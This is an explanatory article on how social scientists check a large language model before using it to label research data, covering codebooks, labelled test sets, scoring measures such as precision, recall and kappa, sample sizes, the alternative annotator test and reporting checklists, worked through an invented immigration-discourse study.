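# Checking a language model before using it to label research data: labelled datasets, scored outputs and existing benchmarks

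## What does it mean to check a language model before using it to label data?

Annotation means assigning a category, a score or an extracted value to each item in a research corpus, such as a newspaper article, interview transcript, photograph or patient record. For decades people did this by hand. A research team wrote a codebook, which defines each label and gives rules for assigning it, then trained and paid a few assistants to apply it. Since about 2023, many researchers have instead used large language models (LLMs), programs that are trained on very large amounts of text and can follow written instructions. An LLM can label tens of thousands of short texts in the time an assistant needs for a few hundred.

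A language model's labels nearly always look usable, whether or not they are right. To check them, a researcher can compare them with labels people gave the same items, have people or other models score the model's answers, or rely on tests others have already run. These checks measure different things, which is easiest to see in a single project.

### One project, from question to estimate

*A Primer for Evaluating Large Language Models in Social-Science Research* (Abdurahman, Salkhordeh Ziabari and colleagues, 2025) works through an invented study of how people argue about immigration on social media. The researchers in the study suspect that supporters and opponents of immigration appeal to different moral values. They take their categories from moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that groups moral concerns into "individualizing" values, which protect individuals (care and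 fairness), and "binding" values, which hold groups together (loyalty, authority and purity). They hypothesize that supporters use individualizing language and opponents use binding language.

A construct is a concept that researchers want to measure. This study has two, the stance of a post and its moral framing, and the codebook records the decisions about what counts as an instance of each. The researchers then write two prompts, the instructions that go to the model with each post. One gives a one-line definition of each moral foundation and tells the model to list the values that the post expresses. The other asks for the stance and includes one example each of a pro-immigration, an anti-immigration and a neutral post. The researchers use a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and set its temperature, which controls how random the output is, to 0.7. They run the model five times on each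 post and keep the majority answer. If the model returns something not on the list, they retry up to three times and then drop the post.

The annotation setup is the exact combination of model version, prompt, settings and rule for reading the answer. A check tests the whole setup, so its result may not hold if any part changes.

Finally, the researchers fit a logistic regression to see whether individualizing language predicts a pro-immigration stance. A logistic regression estimates how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome shift with other variables. The coefficient on individualizing language is their downstream estimate, meaning the average, difference or regression coefficient that a study computes from its labels.

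Error can enter at each of these steps, beginning with the construct. Projects that measure "protest" define it differently, as Halterman and Keith point out in *Codebook LLMs* (2024). A dataset on political violence in Pakistan excludes non-violent protests, while a common scheme for coding news events includes them, so a story about a non-violent protest should get different labels in the two projects. A model given only the word "protest" will apply whatever meaning it learned in training. In *What is a protest anyway?* (2025), Halterman and Keith distinguish errors caused by an incomplete definition in the codebook from errors in applying a definition. A more accurate model makes fewer errors of the second kind, but it will reproduce the mistakes of an incomplete codebook more consistently.

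A team has trouble noticing gaps in its own codebook because its trained coders fill them from memory. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, give the example of a codebook for statements about the outcomes of European Council summits. After several rounds of training, the original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78. (Alpha measures agreement beyond what the label frequencies alone would produce; 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.) Independent coders, who had only the published codebook to work from, as an LLM would, reached about 0.43.

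The wording of the prompt also matters. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (Pita, 2026) collects several experiments on moral foundations, the labels that the immigration study needs. In one experiment, a model marked "authority" 96% more often than human coders did. With worked examples added to the prompt, it marked "authority" 38% less often than the coders did on the same texts. Labels for "care" stayed stable under similar changes. Some of the models in these experiments, such as GPT-4, are now several generations old. Current models may handle "authority" better, but a researcher would have to test that.

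Dropping unreadable answers can also bias the sample if the model gives more of them for one side's posts than for the other's. Errors that look tolerable on average can still differ between the groups the study compares. If the model misses binding language mainly in pro-immigration posts, for example, the regression will favour the hypothesis whether or not it is true. Pita describes a similar problem in a study by Ashwin and colleagues, in which LLMs coded 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. For ten of the nineteen codes, the best model's errors varied with interviewees' characteristics, and for one code the pattern was strong enough to reverse a finding.

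Researchers cannot observe the true label of a post, so they compare the model's labels with those of people, who also make mistakes. For that reason, *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) lists the choice of experts or crowd workers as a source of measurement error, along with the guidelines, the prompt and the model.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far repeated or independent labelling gives the same result. Validity is how far the evidence supports interpreting the labels as measures of the construct, and it can be very low even when reliability is high.

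In *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) used an LLM to score 348 submissions to a European Commission consultation on AI regulation. The organisations that wrote the submissions had also filled in a questionnaire. The LLM scored each submission five times, from 0 to 5, on concern about safety, concern about rights and the importance of explainable systems. The five runs were almost identical, with intraclass correlations above 0.99 (1 is perfect agreement), but the scores' correlations with the organisations' questionnaire answers ranged from 0.03 to 0.18.

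The scores were not necessarily wrong, because the prompt and the questionnaire measured different things. The prompt captured how prominently a text voices a concern, whereas the questionnaire measured how strong organisations said the concern was. An organisation may have reasons to sound more worried in public than on a form, and business associations showed that pattern most clearly. The scores might therefore suit a study of public rhetoric, but not a study of what organisations report believing. Because labels can be valid for one use and not another, a researcher has to decide what they should measure before a check can be very informative.

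Agreement between a model and human coders is better evidence than agreement between a model and itself. But Pita counts it only as reliability, because the model may reach the coders' label through a surface feature that tends to accompany the construct. People and models can also make the same mistake. In a study of speed-dating transcripts by Matz and colleagues, which Pita cites, ChatGPT's and human readers' judgements of romantic attraction correlated more strongly with each other (0.21 to 0.35) than with whether the daters exchanged contact details (about 0.12).

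This view is stricter than that of most working researchers, and part of the disagreement is about terminology. If a model reproduces the coders' labels on new posts from the same corpus, how well its labels measure the construct depends largely on how well the coders' labels do.

### Three ways to check

A coder labels an item directly, without seeing the model's answer, while a rater scores an answer the model has already given. The same person could do both jobs, but the jobs need separate names because they produce different evidence.

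**Comparing the model's labels with coders' labels.** A labelled dataset consists of posts from the researcher's own corpus, or a similar one, labelled by people who did not see the model's answers. The immigration researchers draw 1,000 posts at random and have coders label them using the codebook. They then run their annotation setup on the same posts and compare the two sets of labels using measures such as precision (the share of the model's positive labels that are right) and recall (the share of truly positive posts that it finds). This measures how closely the setup reproduces these coders' labels, under this codebook, for posts from this corpus. In the invented study, the model gets 90% of the labels right, and the researchers accept that because people agree with one another on stance about as often.

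When researchers **have raters score the outputs**, each rater sees the post and the model's answer side by side and applies a rubric, which is a set of criteria and a scale fixed in advance. For the immigration posts, the rubric might ask whether the wording of the post supports each value the model listed and whether the model missed an obvious one. The rater may be a person or another language model, which researchers call an LLM judge. This check tests whether an answer meets the stated criteria when a rater inspects it. It suits tasks with many acceptable answers, such as summarising a post's argument in one sentence, where no coder's wording would match the model's exactly. A drawback for fixed categories is that a rater who sees "care, fairness" beside a post may find it reasonable, even though the same person would have written "authority" without seeing the model's answer.

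**Relying on existing benchmarks or results.** A benchmark is a published set of tasks with a scoring rule, built to compare models. The researchers could cite GPT-4o's score on a public test of stance detection, or a paper in which the same model labelled moral language in other posts. This takes an hour of reading and tells them whether the model, or one like it, has done well on similar work. They still have to infer how well it will label their own posts, because the corpus, the codebook and usually the prompt are different. Public tests also carry a risk of contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, which can produce a higher score than the model would get on new material.

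### When is a citation enough?

Abdurahman and colleagues say that researchers who use LLMs to classify text should confirm the output by citing earlier work that validated the model on the same task or by running a new validation. They expect citation to suffice only rarely. Companies change their proprietary models, so a published result may describe a version that no longer exists. They cite a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51.1% within three months. Earlier tests would also have to cover enough domains, sources and types of text to make success in the new setting likely. They write that few models are both stable and that thoroughly tested, but that this could change.

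Stability is less of a concern for researchers who use an open model, whose files they can keep, or a dated version that the provider promises not to alter. Coverage is still a concern, because good results on English tweets in one study don't show how well a model will label transcripts of town meetings in another, even if the model hasn't changed.

The primer gives an example of new validation: three people might code 100 of 1,000 survey responses, and if the LLM agrees with them well enough, it codes the other 900 alone. Matter and colleagues annotated about 3,000 social media posts for hateful language, used them to compare models and prompts, and then had the chosen model label the remaining 45,611.

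Researchers should define the sample in advance and justify their choice, for example a random draw or a draw stratified by the groups that the study compares. Otherwise they could pick the cases on which the model and the coders happen to agree. Abdurahman and colleagues liken this to p-hacking, which means running many analyses and reporting the ones that came out significant. In the immigration example, the researchers improve their prompt on a small part of the human-labelled posts and only then run it on the full set, because a prompt tuned on all of the test posts would score better there than on the rest of the corpus. They also check whether the model makes more errors on one stance or moral value than on others.

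The plan can change. When the first 1,000 posts contain too few pro-immigration ones, the researchers enlarge the sample to 2,000 and say so in their report.

### What researchers do in practice

In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) examined how published studies do this. They collected 2,143 papers published between 2022 and September 2025 in eight leading journals covering political science, sociology, psychology and general behavioural science. Only 27 of these papers prompted an LLM to produce a category or number for a social concept. They contained 50 measurement tasks, of which 47 were annotation and three were simulated survey answers. None of the 27 papers came from a sociology journal.

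Eight of the 50 tasks, spread over 6 papers, had no reported validation. Five of those eight supplied measurements for the paper's main study. One team had an LLM label headlines for four concepts but validated only the concept closest to its main question. This suggests to Desai and colleagues that researchers sometimes skip validation more because of their priorities than because they lack methods.

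Researchers who validated an LLM mostly compared its output with an accepted measure of the same concept (39 tasks according to the survey's text, 38 according to one of its figures). People supplied the comparison data for 30 tasks. Researchers used another computational method, such as a word-counting dictionary, for 16 tasks, some of which also used data from people. They often didn't show that the dictionary worked on their texts. Samples could be tiny; in one case, coders had labelled 50 of 68,000 posts.

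Desai and colleagues treat comparison with an accepted measure as one of six kinds of evidence. The right-hand column below shows how each kind applies to the immigration project.

| Kind of validity | Question | A check on the immigration labels |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the labels look plausible? | Read some labelled posts and see whether the split between supporters and opponents is believable |
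| Convergent | Do they reproduce an accepted measure of the same construct? | Compare them with coders' labels on a random sample |
| Hypothesis | Do they give results that theory or earlier research would predict? | See whether authors who call themselves conservative use more binding language |
| Predictive | Do they go along with outside quantities that they should relate to? | Compare stance labels with the authors' donations to campaigns for or against immigration |
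| Discriminant | Do they pick up a neighbouring concept instead? | Try posts that are furious in tone but favour immigration |
| Content | Do they cover every part of the construct? | Examine each moral value separately, including the rare ones |

These kinds of validation are not interchangeable. The immigration researchers could hardly validate their labels by showing that opponents use more binding language, since that is the claim the labels are supposed to test. A rater's approval of finished outputs may also be weaker evidence than it seems. Desai and colleagues classify one such exercise, in which people verified a random sample of 100 outputs, as face validity.

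Of the 42 tasks with some validation, 28 had only one kind. Desai and colleagues object to relying on convergent validity alone because a model that matches an earlier measure also reproduces that measure's flaws. For 29 tasks, the researchers referred to the concept with only a word or short phrase, and only 4 tasks had a prompt containing a detailed definition with rules for what to include and exclude. Of the 27 papers, 22 reported their prompts, but only 4 explained how the researchers turned the model's reply into a label.

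These totals come from only 27 papers, and they may understate validation because a check that authors ran but did not mention would count as missing. They may well overstate it for studies that simply use an LLM to get labels, because 21 of the 50 tasks served to evaluate LLMs for social-science work, where one would expect a comparison with human labels. The methodological literature has not always encouraged validation either. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reviewed 93 papers and found that a large fraction recommended LLM annotation without rigorous validation.

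### What authors have to report

Journals could ask for more, and they now have a checklist for doing so. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) introduced GUIDE-LLM, a list of 14 items that authors fill in to document how they used a model. A panel of experts settled the items through a Delphi process, judging proposals over several rounds. To be included, an item needed more than two thirds of the 80 votes in the final round.

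GUIDE-LLM's item on human validation passed with 85%. Under this item, authors should describe who examined the outputs, what expertise those people had and how independently they worked, including whether they annotated items on their own or merely approved the model's answers afterwards. Authors should also report how they selected outputs for review, how they resolved disagreements, how far the reviewers agreed, and whether they used the human feedback only to validate the labels or also to improve the prompt. Readers could then tell whether the model's labels were compared with coders' labels or scored by raters, which they could not tell from the phrase "we validated the labels".

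An item on contamination, or training-data leakage, got less support. Only 56.2% of the panel voted to include it, so it is optional. Researchers can use it to report whether their test material might have been in the model's training data and what they did about it, such as rephrasing items or using texts that are not widely available. Several experts explained informally that they had voted for items that apply to nearly every study and did not think the rejected ones unimportant. That is a fair reason for a short list, but it lets researchers who rely on a public benchmark complete the core checklist without discussing the main threat to their evidence.

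In GUIDE-LLM, Feuerriegel and colleagues require no particular validation protocol or minimum level of agreement, partly because full human review is impractical in some projects and partly because human reference labels can themselves be biased. The GUIDE-LLM website recommends filling in the form during the research and describes complete reporting as an ideal, not a requirement. The entry for human validation offers the boxes "Yes", "No" and "N/A", so authors can complete it without having done any human validation.

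## How is a model tested against a labelled dataset?

Researchers count how often the model's labels match the coders'. How far they can trust the result depends on how they drew the sample, how the coders worked and whether anyone used the test texts to improve the prompt.

### Codebook, sample and coders

Testing starts with the codebook. *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation* (Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching, 2023) recommends giving the coders and the model the same codebook, which also serves as the model's prompt. If the coders have a page of rules and the model has one line, they may disagree only because their instructions differed.

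A good codebook settles borderline cases. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) uses one that scores how specific a student's weekly study goal is. A goal of preparing for the tutorial scores 0. It scores 1 if the student adds that this means reading all the materials for Friday morning, and 2 if the student names the five assigned articles.

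The researchers then draw the sample. In a simple random sample, every text has the same chance of selection, so the model's score on the sample estimates its score on the whole corpus. In a stratified sample, they first divide the corpus into groups and draw from each. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), on a grammatical construction in English, grouped texts by combination of decade and genre and drew from each group in proportion to its size. Drawing in proportion keeps the sample representative and makes it less likely to miss a small group by chance. If researchers draw more than a group's proportional share, they have to correct for that later with weights.

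At least two coders label every text in the sample, independently and without seeing the model's answers. They can practise together beforehand on other texts. The researchers calculate the coders' agreement before any discussion, because discussion removes the disagreement they are trying to measure. If agreement is poor, they revise the codebook and start again with new texts. Persistent disagreement may also mean that some texts have no single right answer, which would undermine the use of agreed labels as a standard. If agreement is acceptable, the researchers settle the remaining differences by discussion, a third person's decision or, with three or more coders, a majority vote. They should keep each coder's original labels as well as the agreed ones, so that they can compare the model with a human coder.

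### Why the test texts must stay untouched

The first prompt is rarely the best one. Fang and colleagues tested theirs on ten student dialogues and got a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.222 against the expert labels. The model scored seven of the ten one point too high and none too low. Its written explanations suggested that this was because it gave credit for goals that were measurable and actionable, which the codebook treats as separate qualities. After they revised the prompt several times, alpha reached 0.894.

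Revising a prompt like this is sensible, but its score on the texts that guided the revisions will be too high, because some of the changes will fit oddities of those texts. When researchers try several prompts and keep the one with the highest score, that score also tends to be high partly by luck, which Fang and colleagues call the winner's curse.

Suppose that ten prompts would each find 80% of the positive texts in the corpus, and researchers test all ten on a sample with 40 positives. Their scores will vary by chance, and if the prompts' errors are independent, the best of the ten will find about 89% of the sample's positives on average. Real prompts make many of the same errors on the same texts, so the best score usually overstates the prompt's performance by less than this. Researchers need fresh texts to measure the overstatement.

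Fang and colleagues therefore divide the labelled texts into three parts. Researchers use 10–20% to explore, reading the model's errors and rewriting the prompt as often as they like. They use 40–60% to compare a fixed list of candidate prompts and pick one. The remaining 20–30% is the test part, which they do not use until the end. Researchers with only one or two candidate prompts could use a much smaller middle part. Having enough positive texts in the test part matters more than the size of the middle part. Any worked examples in the prompt must come from outside the test part.

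Pangakis and colleagues had GPT-4 repeat 27 annotation tasks from published social science. They used a simpler split, with one part of the labelled data for improving the codebook and one for testing. One round of revision improved accuracy modestly, but recall fell in more tasks than it rose. They note that if the revision changes the codebook fundamentally, the coders may have to label the texts again. Otherwise the model would be tested against labels based on the old definitions.

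The researchers finalize the whole annotation setup before they look at the test part of the dataset, and then score the setup once. If it takes the majority of five runs, as in the immigration study, scoring it once means taking one five-run vote per post. It is also legitimate to repeat the whole procedure and report the average score, but not to report only the best one. Repeating the procedure also shows how much the scores vary. If the score is disappointing, the researchers can revise the prompt, but they will then need new test texts.

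### From counts to scores

Suppose the test part of the immigration study contains 400 random posts, and the coders found appeals to purity in 40 of them. The model finds 32 of these, misses 8, and wrongly marks 16 other posts as appealing to purity.

| | Coders: purity | Coders: no purity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: purity | 32 true positives (TP) | 16 false positives (FP) | 48 |
| Model: no purity | 8 false negatives (FN) | 344 true negatives (TN) | 352 |
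| Total | 40 | 360 | 400 |

All the usual scores come from these four counts.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all texts | 376 / 400 = 94% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 32 / 48 = 67% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 32 / 40 = 80% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.73 |
| Cohen's kappa | (observed − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) | (0.94 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = 0.69 |

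An accuracy of 94% is only four percentage points better than a program would score by answering "no" every time. That program would be right about all 360 posts without purity language but would miss all 40 posts with it. Precision and recall reveal this weakness because neither counts true negatives. A third of the posts that the model marked as purity are false alarms, and it missed a fifth of the real ones. F1 combines precision and recall into one number that lies closer to the lower of the two.

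Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond chance. The coders label 10% of the posts "purity" and the model labels 12%. If the two sets of labels were unrelated, both would be "yes" for 0.10 × 0.12 = 1.2% of posts and "no" for 0.90 × 0.88 = 79.2%, giving 80.4% agreement by chance. The actual agreement is 94%, which is 13.6 points above chance out of a possible 19.6, so kappa is 0.69. A program that always answers "no" gets a kappa of zero.

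High accuracy has hidden weak results in practice too. GPT-4's median accuracy was 0.85 across the 27 tasks that Pangakis and colleagues repeated, but either precision or recall was below 0.5 in nine of them. Newer models would probably do better on many of those tasks, but accuracy would still overstate their performance when a label is rare.

When there are more than two labels, researchers calculate precision and recall for each one. For ordered scales, they can use a weighted kappa, which penalises a two-point error more than a one-point error. For continuous scores, they should report the average size of the error as well as a correlation, because a correlation stays the same if the model scores every text one point too high.

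### How many texts are enough?

The recall of 80% rests on only 40 posts. A confidence interval shows how much it could be off through the luck of the draw. A good choice for small samples is the Wilson interval, which for a proportion p among n cases is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.8 and n = 40 it runs from about 65% to 90%. The model might be missing one purity post in ten or one in three. The precision of 67% is hardly more certain, with an interval from about 53% to 78%.

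To plan a sample, researchers can work backwards from the precision they want. The margin of error is roughly e = z × √(p(1 − p)/n), so the number of cases they need is

n = z² × p(1 − p) / e²

Measuring a recall near 80% with a margin of 5 points takes about 246 positive posts (3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025). When positives are rare, the cost of labelling enough posts to find them begins to limit the test. If one post in ten is positive, the coders have to label about 2,460 random posts to find 246 positives, and if one in a hundred is, they have to label about 24,600.

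Researchers can easily apply the formula to the wrong quantity. *IncompeBench* (2026), a benchmark for music search, used it to choose 385 pairs of queries and songs for people to review, which gives a margin of at most 5 points for a share of all the pairs. It also spread the sample across the relevance labels. If a researcher instead drew 385 random posts at 10% prevalence, only about 38 would be positive. Recall is calculated from those positives alone, so its margin would be about 13 points.

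Pangakis and colleagues suggest labelling 250 to 1,250 randomly chosen texts, and many more if under 1% are positive. If 10% are positive, that gives 25 to 125 positives. A recall near 80% can then be estimated to within about 16 points with 25 positives, or 7 points with 125. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* sets a stricter target, a margin of 1 point for overall accuracy, which takes about 1,476 texts if accuracy is around 96%. A small corpus needs only n / (1 + (n − 1)/N) texts, where n is the number needed before adjusting for corpus size and N is the size of the corpus. For a corpus of 5,000 texts, this reduces the 1,476 to 1,140.

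These recommendations differ partly because they are meant for estimating different quantities. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) notes that there is no widely used method for deciding how many items people must review. A sensible start is to choose the score that matters most for the study, often the recall of the rarest label, and calculate how many items are needed to estimate it.

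### Oversampling rare labels

Researchers can find positives faster by sampling more heavily from the posts most likely to be positive. Suppose a corpus has 40,000 posts, and a list of purity words flags 5,000 of them. The researchers label 250 flagged posts and 350 others. Each flagged post in the sample then has a weight of 20, because it stands for 20 posts in the corpus, and each of the others has a weight of 100.

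| | Flagged posts | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | 5,000 | 35,000 |
| Labelled by coders | 250 | 350 |
| Weight | 20 | 100 |
| Positives among those labelled | 150 | 10 |
| Positives the model found | 135 | 4 |

The coders found 160 positives by labelling 600 posts, whereas a random sample of that size would have contained about 60. Without weights, the model's recall is 139 / 160, or 87%. With weights it is (135 × 20 + 4 × 100) / (150 × 20 + 10 × 100), or 77.5%. The unweighted figure is too high because the word list picks out posts full of obvious purity words, which are also easy for the model to label. Precision, F1 and kappa need the same weights. If researchers balance a sample across labels, as Fang and colleagues advise, they also need to weight any score meant to describe the corpus.

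Oversampling improves the recall estimate only slightly here, even with 160 positives in the sample. The weighted recall has a margin of about 10 points, compared with about 11 for 600 random posts. The ten positives outside the word list represent a quarter of all positives in the corpus, and ten posts are too few to show reliably how the model handles that quarter. The gain is large only when the filter misses few positives. Labelling only flagged posts would be worse still, because the test would exclude every purity post that the word list missed. Having many positive examples is still useful for improving a prompt, whatever the weights.

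### Reading the errors and testing again

Researchers should repeat the calculation for each group that the study compares. Suppose that 20 of the 40 purity posts come from supporters of immigration and 20 from opponents, and that the model finds 14 and 18 of them. Recall is 70% for supporters and 90% for opponents, which would be a serious imbalance in a study of how the two sides argue. But the margin of error on that 20-point difference is about 24 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Researchers who need to compare groups therefore have to draw a sample with enough positives in each group.

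Researchers should also read the texts on which the model and the coders disagree. Fang and colleagues list three possible reasons for a disagreement: the coders made a mistake, the model returned a value outside the permitted range, or it missed a nuance in the instructions. Correcting the coders' mistakes is reasonable, but if researchers re-examine only the disagreements, every correction in the model's favour raises its score, while texts that the model and the coders both got wrong in the same way go unnoticed. It is fairer to re-examine some of the agreements too, and to report the score before and after the corrections.

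A new model version or a reworded prompt calls for a new test, and even a technical setting can affect the results. *Close to Human-Level Agreement* (2024), a preprint on violent language in an online forum, reports that the number of posts sent to the model in a single request, which ranged from 10 to 200, significantly affected GPT-4's sensitivity. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) recommends that researchers report at least the model, the date, how they accessed it, all the settings and the full prompt. Without such a record, nobody can tell later whether the setup has changed.

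Once the labels exist, retesting takes little work, since researchers only have to run the new setup on the old test texts. But if they keep using those texts to choose between models or prompts, the winner's curse affects the test scores too, and the chosen setup will tend to look more accurate than it is. Researchers who expect to change models should set aside some labelled texts for later tests.

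### What score is good enough?

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that there is no universal standard for whether an F1 of 0.6 is sufficient. Argyle and colleagues doubt that any single statistical test could cover the range of tasks researchers give to LLMs. Fang and colleagues advise setting a target before annotation begins, based on how the labels will be used.

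In the 400-post example, the same result could be a pass or a fail, depending on how the researchers will use the labels. If they want candidates for people to read, the 16 false alarms add a few minutes of reading, and the model is good enough if they can accept missing a fifth of the purity posts. If they want to estimate how common purity language is, the model's labels give 48 / 400, or 12%, while the coders' labels give 10%. An estimate that is a fifth too high may be unacceptable despite the 94% accuracy. Errors can also distort regression results, and no pass mark on these scores rules that out.

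Researchers should compare any target with the lower end of the score's confidence interval. For example, a recall of 80% on 40 positives does not establish that recall exceeds 70%. A target that appears only after the score is known is hard to take seriously, so researchers can also record it before the test, for instance in the preregistration that Abdurahman and colleagues list as an optional step.

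Many researchers compare the model's agreement with human coders to the coders' agreement with each other. *Investigating the increase of violent speech in Incel communities* (Matter, Schirmer and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. It studied a forum with more than 6.9 million posts for "incels", men who see themselves as unable to find a partner. One of the researchers and an assistant each labelled 3,028 random posts as non-violent, explicitly violent or implicitly violent, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.65. The best GPT-4 setup reached 0.54 with the researcher and 0.62 with the assistant, and the researchers then used it to label the rest of the study's posts.

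This was a large and careful test by the standards of the time, and few later studies have labelled as many texts. It still had two weaknesses that would tend to raise the score. Matter and colleagues used the same 3,028 posts to "tune and evaluate" the models, and while improving the prompt they repeatedly looked at the posts GPT-4 got wrong. They also excluded posts that a coder had marked as unclear, although the forum has many such posts and the model later had to label them. With so many posts the inflation may well be small, but measuring it would take a sample that wasn't used for tuning, and the study has none. Rare labels are a problem even in a sample this large. Matter and colleagues estimate that 3.79% of posts contain implicit violence, which would be only about 115 of the labelled posts.

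Agreement between two people and agreement between a person and the model should be compared on the same texts. In *Auto-Features* (2026), a corpus of car adverts, kappa was 0.641 between two people, on the 108 tasks that both had done, and 0.682 between a person and the model, on all 1,301 tasks. *Auto-Features* therefore claims only that the model is as reliable as one additional human annotator.

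### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues turned that claim into a statistical test. Their alternative annotator test compares the model with each human coder in turn, to see which of them agrees better with the remaining coders. It can run with two coders, but Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three, because with two the reference is a single person's labels. For coders A, B and C, it works like this:

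1. Leave out coder A and use the labels of B and C as the reference.
2. For each text, work out what share of B and C the model agrees with, and what share A agrees with. If B and C both chose "purity", the model chose "purity" and A did not, the model wins that text. A tie counts as a success for both.
3. Calculate how often the model did at least as well as A, and how often A did at least as well as the model. Suppose that in 100 texts they tie on 80, the model wins 8 and A wins 12. The model's rate is 88% and A's is 92%.
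4. Subtract an allowance, written ε, from A's rate, because a model costs less than a person. Then use a t-test to see whether the model's rate is significantly higher than what is left. With ε = 0.15 the model has to beat 77%, and its 88% is enough (p is about 0.008). With ε = 0.1 it has to beat 82%, and the evidence is too weak (p is about 0.09).
5. Do the same for B and C, and correct the p-values for having run several tests.
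6. Work out the winning rate, the share of coders whom the model beat. It passes if the rate is at least 0.5, which with three coders means beating two.

As a rule of thumb, Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 when the coders are experts, 0.15 when they are trained assistants and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. ε is higher for experts because they are expensive, so replacing them saves more. The t-test needs at least 30 texts. In their experiments, 50 to 100 texts were usually enough with ε = 0.2, and 100 to 150 with ε = 0.1. If only one expert is available, they suggest recruiting less qualified coders and testing whether the model's labels or those coders' labels are closer to the expert's.

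The result depends heavily on the allowance, ε. When Calderon and colleagues tried different values on four models, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset with ε above 0.3, and nearly all failed with ε below 0.05. They accept any value that researchers can justify, so researchers still have to judge how much worse the model may be, given what it saves. That is a better question than whether a score of 0.6 is enough.

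Rare labels cause a more serious problem, because a model can pass without ever finding one. If three experts agree perfectly on 100 posts, 10 of them positive, a model that always answers "no" ties with each expert on 90 posts and loses on 10. Its rate is 90% and theirs is 100%, but with ε = 0.2 it has to beat only 80%, so it passes against all three. Something similar happened in the experiments. On a task where people gave summaries the top score for consistency 89% of the time, the only model to pass was a small one, Mistral 7B, which also gave the top score unusually often. Calderon and colleagues propose a version of the test that weights the texts to correct for such imbalance. For a label like purity, researchers should use that version and also report precision and recall.

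A model passes more easily when the human coders are careless, so a researcher could get a pass by hiring careless coders. The only protection against this is to report who the coders were and how well they agreed, and to use a smaller ε and more texts when agreement is low.

The test is also limited in practice because the same coders have to label all the texts, and crowd workers often label a few and leave. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of texts, takes three human labels for each and replaces one of the three with the model's label. It then calculates Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. The model passes if, with 95% confidence, the replacement raises disagreement (1 minus alpha) by less than a tenth. Because alpha corrects for chance, the model that always outputs "no" would fail against the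 three experts. About 100 texts are often enough for this test too.

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) proposes a related test, but for equivalence. Its worked example requires at least 80 texts. Omar and colleagues object that an equivalence test also rejects a model that agrees with the coders more than they agree with each other. That would be a strange reason to reject a model in most annotation projects, although it makes sense in a study of how people's judgements differ.

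Omar and colleagues ran their test with 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. The pass rate rose to 47% when each model used its best of up to five prompting methods. Some of that rise may be due to chance (the winner's curse), because the best method was chosen on the same texts used to decide whether the model passed. Many of the 18 were small open models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most successful, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompting method.

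The results depended heavily on the task. Every model passed when judging sentiment in restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where alpha was 0.90 among the human coders and fell to 0.61 or lower with every model.

One dataset of images came with independent correct answers, so Omar and colleagues could check the test's verdicts against them. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. Most datasets have no such answers, so a pass shows only that the model's labels are consistent with those of the dataset's coders. A pass shows very little when the coders barely agree with each other. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once the coders' alpha fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where alpha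 is at least 0.2.

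## What does it cost to build the labelled dataset?

Human labels account for most of the cost of testing a model, because the model's own labels are cheap. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) found that a ChatGPT label cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the price of a crowd worker's, and that comparison helped make LLM annotation popular. The figure excludes the cost of the trained assistants who coded the same texts, whose labels were needed to measure ChatGPT's accuracy.

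### Where the time goes

Writing the codebook mainly takes the researchers' own hours, which seldom appear in a budget. The first version usually leaves some coding questions unresolved. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026), two experts coded 924 sentences from German restaurant reviews, recording what each sentence praised or criticised and which words referred to it. They worked in five batches, and after each one they compared labels, discussed disagreements and amended the guidelines. Their agreement, measured as an F1 score, rose from 0.63 in the first batch to 0.77 in the last. They then revised their labels for 48 sentences.

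Coders need training too, and some drop out or fail. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) recruited eight crowd workers to label German TikTok comments for hostility towards immigrants, and kept six after a qualifying test on 50 comments.

A second coder doubles the wage bill, and then someone, often the most senior person on the project, has to settle the disagreements. If two coders agree on 85% of 500 posts, settling the other 75 takes two and a half hours at two minutes each.

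Running candidate models and prompts costs little by comparison, and so does repeating the test on the old posts when a provider changes or withdraws a model. But if the old model becomes unavailable when the researchers are halfway through the corpus, they may have to relabel the first half with the new one.

### What coders charge

The price of a single coding (one person's label for one text) varies more than tenfold across figures published in 2026. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, paid students and crowd workers at the high end of this range to decide whether "they" in a Reddit comment meant several people, one particular person or an unspecified person. *A Hybrid Framework for Song Lyric Annotation Based on Human-LLM Alignment* (2026) estimates the cost of labelling emotion in songs.

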